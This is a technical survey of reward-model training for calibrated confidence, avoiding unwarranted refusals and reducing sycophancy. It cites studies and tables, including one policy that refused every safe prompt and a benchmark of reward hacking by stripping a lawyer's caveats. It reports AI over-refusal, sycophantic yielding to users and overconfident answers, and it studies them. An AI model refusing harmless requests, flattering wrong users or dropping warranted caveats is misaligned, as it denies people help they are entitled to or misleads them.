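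*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave reward models two copies of the same answer to remove the influence of content. One copy had a confidence score of 7 to 10 appended, and the other had a score of 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the confident copy, whether the original answer was good or bad. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every language model it tested as a judge, including GPT-4o, also marked answers down for expressing uncertainty.

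The effect on trained policies is less consistent. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review, cites evidence that numerical statements of confidence can become better calibrated after RLHF. Some of Leng and colleagues' own results support this. When Llama-3-8B answered without reasoning first, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced its calibration error on four of six tests. Its accuracy also rose on those four, which would bring it closer to the model's high stated confidence.

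Newer reward models still favour confident answers. Fein and colleagues propose that a reward model that can identify the correct answer should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. The five reward models they tested ranked plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. They then removed the direction in each model's internal representation that separates hedged answers from plain ones. Afterwards, the models preferred plain answers on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. The models evidently contained some information about their own reliability that the bias had masked.

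How much to remove varied from model to model. In a related test, Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers. They measured the correlation between the label that each reward model preferred and whether the model had picked the right answer. Results for three of the models at different strengths of removal are below:

| Reward model | Unedited | Half strength | Full strength | 1.5 times |
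|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

At full strength, the correlation doubled in the first model and fell by more than half in the other two. At 1.5 times full strength, it nearly disappeared in all three.

### What happens when a rewriter strips a lawyer's caveats

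*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on caveats that an expert would want to keep. Its benchmark, RewardHackBench, contains 1,203 matched pairs of good and flawed answers in 13 categories. It takes 419 pairs from an existing general-purpose benchmark and adds 784 new ones on law, policy and compliance.

For the 784 professional pairs, two New York lawyers drafted or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to add one specific flaw while keeping its length and structure. Three law students, supervised by lawyers, reviewed every pair. The flawed answers had 1% more words than the good ones on average, so length was not an easy way to tell them apart.

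In the 100 "hedge stripping" pairs, the rewriter removed words such as "likely" and "generally" and presented the conclusions as certain. Another 100 pairs have the opposite fault, with disclaimers in place of the answer. The table shows how often eight open reward models scored the good answer higher on the 70 pairs of each kind held back for testing.

| Reward model | Parameters | Good answer beats stripped caveats | Good answer beats disclaimers |
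|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 21% | 99% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 8 billion | 40% | 93% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 57% | 99% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 63% | 96% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 71% | 83% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 billion | 74% | 64% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 76% | 80% |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 77% | 80% |

The average for stripped caveats is 60%, not far above guessing, and each figure has a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The four reward models that did worst on stripped caveats were also the best four at rejecting disclaimers. A general preference for direct answers would explain both results. If so, training GRM-Llama-3.2 on negatives with added caveats would strengthen a preference that already makes it choose the overconfident legal answer nearly four times in five.

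RewardHackBench classifies hedge stripping, the removal of caveats, as sycophancy, together with disclaimers and reasoning bent towards the outcome the user wants. Removing a caveat doesn't endorse any belief, though the firmer answer may well please the user. The grouping can also hide a low score on hedge stripping. GRM-Llama-3.2 scores 65% for sycophancy overall, the average of 74% for bent reasoning, 99% for disclaimers and 21% for hedge stripping. A developer who saw only the overall score might train against flattery and leave the weakness on hedge stripping unfixed.

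### Fine-tuning compared with editing the reward head

The last step in these reward models is simple. The model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers h, and a fixed list of weights w, called the reward head, turns h into a score:

score = w · h

HARVE, the correction that Liu, Bo and colleagues propose, changes only w:

1. Choose the three or four professional categories in which the reward model does worst on the training pairs.
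2. In each of those categories, find the training pairs where the flawed answer scores higher than the good one.
3. Subtract the good answer's h from the flawed answer's h in each pair and average the differences. The result is a direction that the reward model mistakes for quality.
4. Remove the part of w that lies along these directions, using new w = w − α · (that part of w).

The method needs no gradient training. Liu, Bo and colleagues chose its strength, α, using a separate set of 79 development pairs. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each reward model on the benchmark's 157 training pairs, mixed with 471 or 785 ordinary preference pairs. They trained a small set of added weights for three passes over the data and left the reward head unchanged.

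Hedge stripping was among the categories chosen for all eight reward models. Across these categories, editing raised the good answers' average win rate by 21.1 points over the original models and by 13.7 points over the better fine-tuning run. The individual results imply somewhat larger gains, about 24 and 17 points. Fine-tuning used few benchmark pairs and a low learning rate, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

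Hedge stripping has no separate scores after either treatment, but the sycophancy totals put limits on some of them. Editing raised GRM-Llama-3.2's total from 65% to 90%, so even if the other two kinds of sycophancy pair reached 100%, the good answer must have beaten the stripped one at least 69% of the time, up from 21%. Fine-tuning raised the total only to 73%, which implies at most 46% for hedge stripping unless the other two got worse. Editing produced a higher sycophancy total than fine-tuning for seven of the eight models. The exception, RM-Mistral, reached 94% with fine-tuning and 88% with editing.

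The edits may have gone too far. An α of 1 removes the unwanted directions' effect on the score, and a larger value reverses it. The selected values ranged from 1.10 to 2.50. At 1.25, the reward model penalises the direction a quarter as strongly as it used to reward it, and at 2.50, one and a half times as strongly. An edited reward model could therefore favour needless caveats. The hedge-stripping pairs can't be used to detect this, because the hedged answer is the better one in all of them. Liu, Bo and colleagues also didn't train a policy with the edited reward models.

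### Making the label depend on the caveat

A training set could instead include both sides:

| Situation | Better answer | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| A parent asks about party cake for a healthy child | "A slice or two is fine." | The same, plus advice to ask a doctor first |
| The child has diabetes | The version with the advice | The version without it |
| The claim is well established | Stated plainly | Stated with "probably" |
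| The claim is right about 70% of the time | Stated with "probably" | Stated plainly |

The first two rows use the same two answers with the labels reversed. If the set contains equal numbers of both cases, no fixed bonus or penalty for the caveat can reduce the average loss below 0.69, the value for a tie, so the reward model can do better only by using the prompt. The balance matters because if the caveat is needless in four pairs out of five, the best fixed adjustment is a penalty of about 1.4 points.

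The last two rows are harder to label because someone has to estimate how likely the claim is to be right. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) offers a way to generate suitable answers. The method splits an answer into separate assertions, estimates the model's confidence in each and adds a matching hedge. A developer could then make the negative by swapping the hedges between assertions, so that the two answers differ only in where the hedges appear. This natural extension of the method is untested.

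A grader can also check directly whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness, as in the annotation template from *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026). The template treats the absence of hedging as a sign of confidence. It also distinguishes answers that specify what they are uncertain about from those that express only general doubt, which should help against boilerplate caveats.

Limiting the number of hedges is simpler but cruder. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, allows one free hedge for every 90 words and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each additional hedge. This discourages a model from hedging everything to avoid errors. But a 90-word description with three justified hedges would lose about 18% of its reward, while one with a single needless hedge would lose nothing.

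Labels based only on whether a claim turned out to be right have a less obvious problem. Suppose a plain statement earns a more than a hedged one when the claim is right, and b less when it is wrong. A policy gains by speaking plainly whenever

p · a > (1 − p) · b

If a and b are equal, the policy should drop the hedge from any claim that is more than 50% likely to be right, including the one that is right 70% of the time. The policy would keep the hedge on every claim below 90% only if b were at least nine times as large as a. Balanced pairs of right and wrong answers could therefore produce an overconfident policy.

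### Calibration after reinforcement learning

Leng and colleagues came closest to carrying such conditional pairs through reinforcement learning. They made two new pairs from each ordinary preference pair, each comparing the same answer with high and low stated confidence. The high-confidence version should score higher for the preferred answer, and the low-confidence version should score higher for the rejected one. They fine-tuned existing reward models on these pairs and then trained policies with PPO.

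The table gives averages over their six tests for Llama-3-8B when it answered directly. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. Both trained policies received the same prompts asking for confidence.

| Policy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
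|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Trained with the corrected reward model | 0.37 | 0.56 |

The corrected reward model prevented the loss of discrimination and improved calibration on all six tests. On science questions, the calibration error fell from 0.096 with the ordinary reward model to 0.027 with the corrected one. But the average error was still large, at 0.37, and the stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. One reason may be that the pairs treat the preferred answer as right and the rejected one as wrong, when both could be right or both wrong.

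Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoided this problem by training on questions with known answers. The policy gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p and the policy states its confidence honestly, the expected reward works out at p². The policy therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true confidence. A logarithmic score in place of the Brier term would not guarantee this. An answer with an even chance would then earn about −0.19, and the policy could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong with zero confidence, which earns 0.

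Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which had been removed, and was also tested on six other datasets.

| Model | Error on trained task | Error on other tasks | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.53 | 0.40 | 53.3% |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 53.9% |
| Reward with the Brier term | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% |

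Rewarding correctness alone improved calibration on the trained task but worsened it elsewhere. Adding the Brier term improved calibration in both settings, with only slightly lower accuracy on the trained task (62.1% against 63.0%). Calibration still transferred only partly to new tasks. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) found a similar limit with a reward based on the Brier score alone. The model's calibration error was about 16% on the general-knowledge questions used for training and 33% on school mathematics.

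These policies report numbers, but users mostly read words. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first use reinforcement learning to teach the policy to attach a confidence score to each sentence, rewarding scores that match how consistently the policy gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly. Another language model then turns the scores into hedges suited to the reader. Keeping the wording out of reinforcement learning prevents the policy from settling on one stock hedge, which their measure of faithfulness would not penalise. Human evaluators preferred the resulting hedges to those of the strongest earlier method 96% of the time on average.

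A consistency check can't detect an error when the policy gives the same wrong answer every time. Yona and colleagues call these cases "honest mistakes", which only better knowledge can fix.

None of these experiments tested warnings. The advice about the diabetic child is necessary even if the assistant is sure of every fact in its answer, because harm could still follow. Neither the Brier loss nor repeated sampling measures that harm, so a developer would still need people, or a grader with clear instructions, to decide which warnings belong in which answers.

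## Unwarranted refusals as negatives

A refusal can be the right decision badly expressed, as when an assistant lectures a user who has asked for malware, or the wrong decision, as when an assistant declines to explain how to steal a base in baseball. Both make natural negatives for a reward model. Pairing a lecturing refusal with a brief one trains the model only on manner, while pairing a refusal with an answer trains it on whether to refuse. In the second case, the preferred response depends on the request.

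Pairs in which one answer refuses and the other complies therefore carry more risk than pairs that differ only in whether the answer lectures. A reward model that scores all refusals lower will push the policy towards complying with harmful requests, such as requests to write malware. Scoring all lectures lower will do little harm, because few requests call for one.

### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI used both comparisons in a single system. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) split a policy on unsafe requests into 21 propositions, or yes-or-no statements about an answer. Examples are that the answer contains a short apology and that it criticises the user's morals. A language model grader reads the request and the answer, then estimates the probability that each proposition is true.

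Rules then rank combinations of propositions. In simplified form they look like this:

| Rank | Request that calls for refusal | Request that calls for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Refuses without judging the user | Answers helpfully |
| Less good | Refuses and judges the user | Answers unhelpfully |
| Unacceptable | Answers | Doesn't answer |

The full rules also cover users who talk about harming themselves. A reply to a user in distress must encourage them to seek professional help, but the same encouragement counts against a refusal to write malware.

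Mu and colleagues turned the rules into a reward in four steps:

1. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model trained only to be helpful wrote four answers to order. If the prompt called for refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two refusals with flaws such as judgmental language, and an answer containing the forbidden content.
2. Automatic graders checked that each answer had the intended traits, and the model tried again if it didn't.
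3. The grader's probabilities for the propositions, along with probabilities for overall classes such as "ideal", became numerical features φ of each answer.
4. A fitting procedure chose weights w for these features so that the total reward ranked the four answers correctly.

The total reward is the ordinary reward model's score r plus the weighted features:

total reward = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

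For each pair of answers to a prompt, the fitting procedure minimises a hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 1 − (total reward of better answer − total reward of worse answer))

Suppose the ordinary reward model scores a judgmental refusal 0.3 points above a plain one. The rule-based part must then score the plain refusal at least 1.3 points higher to bring the loss to zero. Once it does, the pair has no further effect. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, keeps falling slightly as the gap widens.

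The fitting procedure uses the synthetic answers to adjust only about 20 weights for each type of request, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The reward model is not retrained and its scores stay fixed, so the negatives shape a small correction to the reward that the policy receives during reinforcement learning. The ideal answers also serve as examples for supervised fine-tuning. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

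### The reward model that made a policy refuse everything

The study's closest evidence on refusal negatives comes from its comparison method. Experienced annotators collected four answers to each of the same safety prompts and rated them from 1 to 7. Mu and colleagues added these ratings to their ordinary preference data, trained a reward model on the mixture and used it to train a policy. That policy had a perfect safety score but refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set.

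The annotators' instructions called for varied answers but did not specify how often a safe prompt should come with a bad refusal, and only a third of the safe prompts had one. There were about as many harmful prompts as safe ones, and most of the harmful prompts had a good refusal as their top answer, so the data contained three times as many highly rated refusals as low-rated ones. A reward model that scored answers only by whether they were refusals would therefore score every refusal higher than other answers.

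The actual reward model scored refusals on safe prompts almost the same as helpful answers. A policy that always refused would therefore earn high scores on harmful prompts and lose very little on safe ones, which probably explains why the trained policy settled on refusing everything. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with bold text showed a similar sensitivity to a small, one-sided batch of pairs.

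To repair the data, Mu and colleagues wrote a list of about 50 refusals. For every safe prompt, they replaced one of the less-than-ideal answers with a refusal from the list. A policy trained with the new reward model no longer refused everything.

This is good evidence that negatives differing in the decision to comply or refuse can change a policy's behaviour through the reward model. But it comes from fixing a failure, not from a controlled experiment. Mu and colleagues didn't vary the number of rejected refusals, so we can't tell how many a developer needs. Because there were just 50 stock refusals, the reward model may also have learned only their wording. We still lack similar evidence for sycophancy.

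Later developers have planned for rejected refusals from the start. The reward-model data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* balance the templated over-refusals with pairs for harmful prompts, in which a safe answer is preferred to a harmful one. Five open models generated the candidates, which makes the wording less uniform. *WildReward* (2026) builds reward-model data from real conversations and users' reactions to them, and uses a language model to sort refusals into justified and unwarranted ones. Users often sound dissatisfied when a dangerous request is refused, so without this check a reward model might learn that the refusal was a mistake.

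### Results after reinforcement learning

Mu and colleagues compared three policies of roughly GPT-4's size after reinforcement learning with PPO. One used only helpfulness data, one used the corrected human safety data, and one used rule-based rewards added to the helpfulness reward model. Team members judged the answers without knowing which policy wrote them. The table also includes automatically graded results from two public prompt sets.

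| Policy | Safe output, human evaluation | Safe requests not refused, human evaluation | Safe requests not refused, XSTest | Safe output, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 69.3% |
| Corrected human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 95.5% | 99.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 99.5% | 96.0% |

Even after the repair, the policy trained on human safety data refused about 15% of the safe requests in the human evaluation, including the question about stealing a base. Rule-based rewards reduced this to 3%, but the policy was no longer perfectly safe.

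The WildChat column measures the loss of safety better than the human evaluation does, because its 790 prompts are real requests that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. In the human evaluation, 283 of the 353 requests were harmless, so most of them gave the policy little opportunity to answer unsafely. On WildChat, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.2% to 4.0%. The grader for this figure used the same propositions as the training reward, but the share also rose under two separate safety classifiers, from about 1% to between 4% and 5%.

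Rule-based rewards also reduced over-refusal when added to reward models that favoured refusal. With a smaller policy, adding them to the reward model trained on human safety data reduced over-refusal by 16 percentage points. Adding them to one trained on outdated safety data reduced over-refusal by 10 points and also improved safety. A developer with an overcautious reward model may therefore be able to correct its effects without retraining it.

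### What over-refusal tests measure

XSTest contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and harmful prompts for comparison. Mu and colleagues tested their human-data policy on 198 of the 250 harmless prompts, and it refused only about nine. In their human evaluation, which included the same 198 prompts, it refused about 43 of 283 harmless requests. Most of those refusals were therefore probably among the other 85 or so requests, which came from real users. A policy can do well on XSTest and still refuse many harmless requests that look suspicious in subtler ways.

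OR-Bench is larger and harder. It has 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories, and researchers often use a subset that remained difficult for strong models. It also includes harmful prompts, because a policy that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) shows why a test needs both safe and unsafe prompts. The researchers gave models 340 safe and 240 unsafe single-turn prompts and graded the answers by hand. DeepSeek-R1 refused about 4% of the safe prompts, at least in part, and 81% of the unsafe ones. For Qwen2-VL, a model that also handles images, the figures were about 27% and 91%. Llama-3.3 came between them on both measures. On the safe prompts alone, DeepSeek-R1 would seem the best calibrated, but part of its lead may come from refusing less in general.

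They also built a test of 30 conversations with 20 requests each. Every request is safe within its scenario, such as a sociology course or a game, but many would look unsafe on their own. Qwen2-VL refused about 70% of them on average, and even DeepSeek-R1 complied with only just over 60%. But the models saw the scenario description only with the first request. After that, they saw the latest request and up to four of their own earlier answers, so some of the refusals may have been reasonable reactions to missing context. A reward model trained on single prompts with over-refusals as negatives would have no examples of this problem.

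### How safety training spreads refusals to harmless requests

Over-refusal can come from fine-tuning as well as from the reward model. Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and research from 2026 has looked at why the refusals spread to harmless requests.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, attribute unwarranted refusals to the stock sentence that opens most refusals. They split each of the refusals to 256 harmful requests into a statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale that explains the danger. They then fine-tuned base models on different versions of these refusals, together with 1,024 ordinary examples. A model trained on both parts refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. A model trained on the rationale alone explained it, and when asked how to blow up a house,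 answered only that doing so was illegal and dangerous.

The wording of the refusals was only part of the reason compliance dropped. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, compliance with the harmless XSTest prompts fell from 71% to 44%, almost as low as the 39% with the refusal statement. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised compliance from 39% to 55%. A fixed opening of any kind seems to make it easier for a model to associate the whole response with a few alarming words in the request. Developers who put the same refusal in the preferred answers of a reward-model dataset might create a similar shortcut, although Kim and Kim didn't test reward models.

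*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents also mentions an office, a cabinet and a list of steps. A model fine-tuned on such requests may treat these details as reasons to refuse. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful request to remove the harm and keep everything else. The filing cabinet request became one for the steps to retrieve documents from an office cabinet legally. They added the rewritten requests, paired with helpful answers, to the training data. About 250 of these matched examples reduced over-refusal far more than about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

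Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain how refusals spread between prompts in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. When a model learns to refuse one prompt, the effect on another depends on how similar their gradients are, meaning how far the two prompts would change the model's weights in the same direction. Lu and colleagues found that harmful prompts and harmless prompts with alarming words had very similar gradients throughout safety training. They therefore added a stage before safety training that uses contrastive learning to push the model's internal representations of the two groups apart, while keeping the later layers frozen.

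The table compares each of these methods with its closest alternative. Higher figures are worse in both of the last two columns.

| Change in training | Policy | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale without the stock refusal | Llama-3.1-8B | 61% → 29% (XSTest) | 2% → 6% (MaliciousInstruct) |
| Matched harmless requests instead of Alpaca, in reinforcement learning | Llama-3-8B, uncensored version | 98% → 57% (OR-Bench, hard subset) | 8% → 25% (SORRY-Bench) |
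| Contrastive stage before safety training | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 29% (OR-Bench) | 5% → 6% (average of five tests) |

The percentages in different rows aren't comparable because the tests and starting models differ. Kim and Kim also used a language model to detect refusals, whereas the other two studies counted refusals of harmless requests by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". A phrase search would miss a refusal that gave only a rationale.

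The matched requests reduced safety the most, though the policy still answered far fewer harmful requests than the 86% it answered before safety training. The contrastive stage reduced safety almost not at all here, but it had other drawbacks. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, a language-model judge preferred the new policy's answers to those of a policy with ordinary safety training only about 46% of the time. Llama-3-8B also lost five points on a set of hard science questions.

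All of these methods change the policy directly, without changing reward-model data. Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning for the result in the table, but a fixed rule supplied the reward. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) also works on the policy, adjusting each fine-tuning update to limit how much it increases the policy's preference for refusing harmless requests.

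Matched requests could still be useful in reward-model data, though none of these studies used them that way. The labels would be reversed between the two requests, as in the balanced pairs for caveats. A refusal would be the better answer to the request to break into the cabinet, and the same refusal would be the negative for the request to retrieve documents legally.

### When penalising refusals costs safety

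A simple calculation shows how a penalty on refusals can reduce safety. Suppose the reward model scores a refusal 2 points above an answer on a harmful request, and mistakenly scores a refusal 1 point above an answer on a harmless one. Suppose also that the policy refuses each request half the time before reinforcement learning, and that the strength of optimisation is 4. The table shows how often the policy would refuse afterwards, according to the formula for an ideal policy.

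| Penalty on refusals | Harmless request refused | Harmful request refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 1.5 points on every refusal | 12% | 88% |
| 1.5 points on unwarranted refusals only | 12% | Almost 100% |

The uniform penalty fixes most of the over-refusal, but the policy now answers the harmful request 12% of the time. The selective penalty doesn't have this side effect. In practice, a penalty will be somewhere between the two, depending on how accurately the reward distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

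Two of Mu and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. When they changed the ratio of harmful to safe prompts in reinforcement learning, they found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. But when they used a larger language model as the grader, over-refusal fell while safety stayed about the same. The total reward misranked 33% of the comparisons involving an ideal answer to a safe request with the smallest grader, but only 1.5% with the largest.

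The choice of harmless examples matters in a similar way. Xue and colleagues also tried rewritten requests that were less similar to the harmful originals. With the closest rewrites, the policy refused 21% of ordinary requests and answered 8% of harmful ones. With looser rewrites, it refused 55% to 60% and answered about 4%. The closest rewrites do the most to stop refusals from spreading to harmless requests, but they also contradict more of what the model learns from the harmful ones. A small model that can't tell the two apart may become less willing to refuse either.

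Reasoning before answering might help a policy detect when a refusal is unwarranted. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that current models often use their reasoning only to confirm a decision they have already made. On harmful prompts, their method rewards the policy for exploring the harmful interpretation in its reasoning and then giving a safe final answer. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a Skywork reward model's score and a language-model judge's helpfulness score.

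The first version of the method added the two rewards for harmful prompts together and applied the total to the whole response. The reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on ordinary tasks, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately solved this, and the resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and compliance among the tested open models of its size. This method changes the reward but doesn't retrain the reward model. It also deliberately produces harmful reasoning, so a developer would need to keep that text from users.

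### Safe completions

Even a perfect grader sometimes couldn't tell whether a request deserves a refusal, because a student and an attacker could use the same words. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3, trained to decide between complying and refusing, gave full technical details when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when a request for the same information began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

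For GPT-5, OpenAI stopped rewarding the policy for making the correct choice between the two. The new reward depends on the answer's content:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. The invented scores below illustrate this for a request that could be innocent or dangerous.

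| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General explanation without dangerous detail | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Full answer with a minor violation | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Full answer with a severe violation | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The bare refusal scores badly without anyone labelling refusals as negatives. Multiplying the scores also means that no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation, whereas in a sum such as the rule-based reward, a high enough helpfulness score could. Multiplying protects less well against minor violations. If the safety grader gave the fourth answer 0.8 instead of 0.6, that answer would earn the highest reward in the table.

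OpenAI tested the change on two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of answers as safe for the model trained on safe completions and 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

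Most of the gain seems to have come from better refusals rather than fewer unwarranted ones. In a larger, automatically graded test, the helpfulness of safe answers rose by more than one point on a four-point scale when the request was malicious, but only slightly when it was harmless or ambiguous. The model trained on safe completions was also slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably less severe, because its unsafe answers were generally less harmful.

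*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) also describes training with several kinds of response to unsafe requests, including a refusal with a brief explanation and an answer to only the harmless part. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses. This improves the manner of the refusals, but users whose harmless requests were refused before still won't get an answer.

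## When the user is right or the praise is earned

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong, and sycophancy negatives contain only that case. A reward model trained on them may learn to score agreement lower in general, and the policy may then contradict users who are right. Researchers have measured this kind of overcorrection in policies, and it can be severe. Penalising praise carries a similar risk, because some praise is accurate and useful.

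### Two rules that fit the same negatives

Suppose that in every sycophancy pair the user is wrong, like the parent who believes that sugar makes children hyperactive, so the correction is always preferred to the agreeing answer. A reward model could rank all these pairs correctly by checking the belief, or by scoring down any answer that agrees. The second rule is easier to learn because it requires no knowledge about sugar. The two rules give different results only when the user is right, for example when another parent writes that sugar does *not* make children hyperactive and the best answer agrees.

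If a reward model can't tell which users are right, the best it can do is give every agreeing answer the same bonus or penalty. Ordinary preference data, in which users are often right, may favour a bonus. In a set made up entirely of sycophancy negatives, the agreeing answer always loses, so the data favour an ever larger penalty, as they would for a phrase that appears only in losing answers. A developer who adds too many negatives could replace a bias towards agreement with a bias against it.

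Training against sycophancy sometimes uses only prompts in which the user is wrong. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) used training prompts in which the user always prefers an incorrect answer. The policy learned to reply as it would have if the user had stated no preference, which is a more careful target than disagreement. But a policy could also fit much of this data by avoiding whatever answer the user names. The sycophancy test counted how often the policy picked the suggested answer, so a policy that avoided every suggestion would get a perfect score.

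### Fewer sycophantic answers, more errors

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 users each state a belief, and 800 of them are right. Training reduces the policy's agreement with wrong users from 50% to 20%, but also reduces its agreement with right users from 95% to 70%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right users contradicted (of 800) | 40 | 240 |
| Wrong users endorsed (of 200) | 100 | 40 |
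| Total errors | 140 | 280 |

A test that included only users who were wrong would show a 60% fall in sycophancy, even though the total number of errors has doubled. Agreement with users who were right fell by slightly fewer percentage points than agreement with users who were wrong, but there were four times as many of them. At that ratio, a 30-point fall in agreement with wrong users reduces total errors only if agreement with right users falls by less than 7.5 points.

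The two kinds of error may not be equally harmful. Endorsing a false belief about a drug dose could be much worse than wrongly questioning a true one. In the example, training prevents 60 false endorsements and causes 200 false corrections, so it is worthwhile if a false endorsement does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false correction. A developer could reasonably accept that trade-off in medicine and reject it for trivia, but would need to measure both error rates to decide.

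### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

The most direct evidence of overcorrection comes from Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They used a two-turn test to separate two reasons why a model might change its answer. The model first answers a question without any hint, and then receives one of two kinds of message:

- **Pressure.** The user writes "I think the answer is ..., are you sure?" and names a wrong answer. If the model's first answer was correct and it switches to a wrong one, it has yielded without support.
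- **Evidence.** The message contains a short note that supports the correct answer. If the model's first answer was wrong and it switches to the correct one, it has updated rationally.

A model that names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto should change its answer after reading an encyclopedia sentence that attributes the concerto to Max Bruch. Ma and colleagues presented each note both as a reference note and as the user's own claim.

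They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (obscure facts), EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false) and AQuA (algebra problems). Before any extra training, three of the models abandoned between 50% and 74% of their correct answers under pressure, averaged over the datasets. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, abandoned only 17%. All four corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers when they received a reference note. When the same text appeared as the user's own claim, they corrected only 40% to 56%.

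Ma and colleagues then used DPO to train each model directly on preference pairs. In one run, the preferred reply kept a correct answer under pressure. In another, it changed a wrong answer in response to evidence. A third run combined both sets of pairs. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. For updating, the first figure is for reference notes and the second is for notes presented as the user's claim.

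| Dataset | Yielding, pressure pairs only | Updating, pressure pairs only | Yielding, both sets | Updating, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1, −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9, +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6, +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5, +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7, −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9, +9.7 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3, −53.2 | +11.1 | +7.3, −0.2 |

The damage was worst on EX-FEVER, where training against pressure reduced yielding by 32.9 points and updating by 48.9 to 53.7 points. If the model's rates before training were the same on the test questions as on the questions Ma and colleagues used for their initial measurements, the trained model still gave in to bare pressure about 58% of the time but accepted a correct reference note about 26% of the time. Training made the model less likely to change its answer in both cases, but no better at telling good reasons from bad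 ones.

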